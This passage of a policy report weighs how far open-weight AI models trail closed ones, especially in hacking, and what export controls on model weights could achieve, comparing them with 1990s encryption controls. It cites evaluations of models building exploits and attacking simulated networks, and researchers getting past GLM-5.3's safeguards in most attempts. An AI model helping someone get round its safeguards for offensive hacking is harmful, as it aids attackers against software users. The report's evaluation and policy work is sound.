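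Developers can slow this kind of spread by publishing less and restricting what each employee sees. Both measures also slow their own research, because staff learn from colleagues and from outside criticism. No study has measured how many months secrecy adds to the gap between laboratories, so officials who restrict foreign researchers know more about the harm to their own country's laboratories than about the benefit.

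### How far open-weight models are behind

On 3 December 2026, Raschka estimated the general gap between open-weight and closed models at about three months. He took the best open-weight model's score on an index by the testing company Artificial Analysis, then looked for the first publicly available closed model to reach it. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

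In cybersecurity, open-weight models were six to seven months behind closed ones in October, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, from the research organisation Epoch AI. *The Epoch Brief*, by Mantell and Stewart (2026), reports that the best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored 160, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). The best closed models had reached 171. Mantell and Stewart warn that some scores rest on only a few tests.

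The two figures differ partly because they describe different dates and models. The gap grows by a day each day until somebody publishes a better open model, then suddenly shrinks. The gap for Kimi K3.1 Pro grew from 64 days to 93 in the 29 days after its release. Epoch measured the cyber gap before Moonshot published that model's weights, but including it might not have changed the result because Moonshot had deliberately reduced its hacking ability, as AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reported.

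The gap also depends on the subject of the test, so a single number hides a lot of variation. Epoch AI found in May that open models had been four months behind on its general index, on average, since January. That is closer to Raschka's figure than to Epoch's own result for hacking, so the difference is not just due to one organisation's method. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its findings, also gives a gap of about seven months for understanding photographs of furniture assembly.

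The measured gap between open and closed models can depend as much on the choice of index as on the subject. Raschka puts Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released on 23 July 2024, only 71 days behind, counting from 13 May, the day OpenAI released GPT-4o. But SemiAnalysis, a research firm, averaged four tests and found that no open model matched GPT-4o until DeepSeek V3 that December, more than seven months after GPT-4o's release.

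Open models also tend to compare better with closed ones on public tests than on private ones. *How far behind are open models?*, an undated online analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models were four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. Developers can tune their models to public questions or accidentally include them in the training data, so the gap measured on public tests may be too small.

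Task length probably matters more for research agents. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute in July, estimated that open-weight models trail the frontier by four months on short hacking tasks and nearly seven on long attacks on simulated networks. Through most of 2025, the institute had measured a gap of six to ten months. It treats the result for long attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests and because a model may stall on them through poor planning rather than a lack of hacking skill. Poor planning would also hold back a research agent.

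Epoch came closer to testing research itself when it gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as analysing data and designing experiments. According to Mantell and Stewart, no model reliably met Epoch's standards, but the closed models did best on well-defined tasks and the open ones struggled even with those. The test was small, with one attempt per task, but it suggests that a laboratory forced to use open-weight agents would lose more than a three-month gap implies. Laboratories that build closed models may also be further ahead than these figures show, because they can use models they haven't released.

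### What the hacking tests found

A joint British and American evaluation from 23 July 2026 shows how large the difference between open-weight and closed models can be in a dangerous field. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) first used ExploitBench, a set of 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web-page code in Chrome. A model has to turn each flaw into a working attack and earns credit for each stage it completes. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, ahead of the previous best open-weight model, GLM-5.2, at 24 per cent. Kimi K3 never reached the last stage, arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any program on the target. The best closed models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

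The second test was the 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models completed it in six or seven. Kimi K3 could therefore sometimes break into a small, weakly defended network without human help.

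The American models ran without their usual safeguards, so the comparison probably overstates the difference for ordinary users. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The simulated network had no defenders. The evaluators estimated Kimi K3's overall cyber ability from ExploitBench alone.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggested that distillation might explain the weak results. This is plausible, since closed models refuse many hacking requests and a model trained on their outputs would have few good answers to learn from. Moonshot may also have trained the model less on hacking. The evaluation did not test either explanation.

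Another Chinese company, Z.ai, soon did much better. By September, its GLM-5.3 model could build complete attacks by itself, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026). Anthropic had announced the first model with this ability, Claude Mythos Preview, five months earlier. The researchers used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of attempts. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in presenting open models as dangerous, but others also found GLM-5.3 unusually capable. The security firm Irregular reported that the model completed 3 of 13 complex attack scenarios at least once, the firm's best recorded result for an openly available model (AsiaOne, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, 2026). Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3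 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, at roughly $1,000 each.

Uren (2026) argued in a Lawfare newsletter in June that progress in open-weight models made the debate about restricting Mythos moot. Kimi K3's results a month later show that this was premature, but by the end of September it was much closer to the truth. Lambert (2026) reconsidered the danger in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* after a wave of serious software flaws was disclosed in October. The disclosures alone don't reveal which models, if any, people used to find the flaws, so they can't show how much of the harm came from open weights.

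### How many people use Chinese open models

*State of AI*, a December 2025 study by OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, covered about 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter's traffic. OpenRouter is a marketplace that passes developers' requests to hundreds of models. Chinese open models' share of weekly tokens rose from a low of 1.2 per cent in late 2024 to almost 30 per cent in some weeks of 2025, and averaged about 13 per cent over the year. Many articles take their figures from this study when they report that Chinese open models grew from about 1 per cent of AI use to about 30 per cent within a year.

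The 30 per cent was a peak share of one marketplace, OpenRouter, which attracts developers who like to compare models and prices. Its figures leave out people who use ChatGPT or buy directly from Anthropic, which makes Chinese models look more popular than they are. They also leave out companies that run downloaded models on their own machines, which makes Chinese models look less popular. The study is good evidence that developers will switch to Chinese models when these are cheap and good enough. It can't show how many customers an American export control would drive away, because developers could still get American models at the time.

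### The encryption controls of the 1990s

The United States has tried before to stop software from spreading. Until 1996 the State Department treated strong encryption software as a weapon, and exporters needed a licence for both finished programs and source code. Companies could easily get permission only for weak versions, typically with 40-bit keys, so they made weaker versions of their web browsers for customers abroad. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, and in 1995 a French student cracked one of these keys in eight days with borrowed computer time.

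Publication was the first thing to undermine the controls on encryption. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released the encryption program PGP in 1991, and it soon spread abroad over the internet. Federal prosecutors investigated him for three years and then dropped the case. The rules did not cover printed books, so in 1995 MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book. Volunteers in Europe later scanned a printed copy of a newer version and legally rebuilt the program from it.

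Commercial pressure probably did more than the courts to relax American controls on encryption exports. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish an encryption program, argued that source code is speech and that the government could not require a licence for it. A federal appeals panel agreed in 1999, but the court withdrew that opinion to hear the case again, and the government relaxed the rules before the rehearing. Another appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code, without deciding whether the controls were lawful. A 1999 survey counted 805 encryption products from 35 foreign countries, and American companies complained that the controls lost them sales and achieved nothing. In January 2000 the Commerce Department allowed exports of retail products with keys of any length after a single review.

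The controls delayed strong encryption in ordinary products for several years, which helped intelligence agencies. They also did lasting damage. In 2015, researchers found that many websites still accepted the weak export-grade keys, so attackers could force a connection to use them.

Open-weight models resemble PGP closely, because anyone can copy them. Closed weights are different. One skilled programmer could write a strong encryption program from published papers, whereas a leading model takes thousands of chips and months of training. Nobody could evade a control on weights with a book, either. At 1,000 bytes to a page, a 2.8-terabyte model would fill:

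(2.8 × 10¹² bytes) ÷ (10³ bytes per page) = 2.8 billion pages

The free-speech argument would also be weaker for weights. Bernstein persuaded judges that programmers read source code to exchange ideas, but nobody can read weights that way, and no court has decided whether publishing them is speech. Unlike Zimmermann and Bernstein, the owners of closed weights don't want to publish their work anyway. A foreign bank that obtained strong encryption in 1995 could use it for decades, whereas a model loses much of its value within a year as better ones appear. A delay of a few months would therefore have achieved almost nothing for encryption, but it could matter for AI.

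### What a few months are worth

A control on a closed model delays the spread of an ability for roughly as long as open-weight models take to match it. If Commerce had kept the June order against Anthropic in force, it would have withheld Fable 5's level of general ability from foreigners for less than five months. On the index Raschka used, Kimi K3.1 Pro overtook Fable 5's general score when its weights came out on 4 November, 148 days after Anthropic released Fable 5. The delay would have been longer for hacking, which worried officials most. In Epoch's October figures, the best open model was still slightly below April's Mythos Preview.

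Defenders can use such a delay. Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, which used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. AISI likewise treats the gap as time to prepare before attackers get the same tools without safeguards. But Woodward and Rogoyski point out that AI may now be finding flaws faster than organisations can fix them. Suppose, as an invented example, that defenders start with 10,000 known flaws and fix half of the remaining ones every two months. The number still open when attackers catch up is:

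after 3 months: 10,000 × (1/2)^(3 ÷ 2) ≈ 3,500

after 6.5 months: 10,000 × (1/2)^(6.5 ÷ 2) ≈ 1,050

The longer delay leaves less than a third as many openings. A delay of a few months therefore helps a lot if defenders work quickly but very little otherwise. An export control that also keeps the model from allied defenders wastes part of that delay.

The benefit is less clear against a rival laboratory, which could still use open models a few months old. Interconnects AI, Lambert's newsletter, argues that the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible, so open models are always catching up. If that holds for research, a three-month lag could matter more each year even if it never grows.

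Government rulemaking is also slow compared with these gaps. BIS took 18 months to replace the Diffusion rule, about six times as long as the general gap in December 2026. A rule written for a particular model would probably be out of date before it took effect, so governments can act in time only through emergency orders or standing rules for the newest models.

Chinese policy could also widen the gap. If Beijing used its draft controls to stop Chinese laboratories from publishing their best models, everyone who relies on open weights, including criminals and foreign start-ups, would fall further behind. American controls would then delay those users for longer, but they wouldn't delay the Chinese laboratories any longer than now, because the laboratories would still have their own models.
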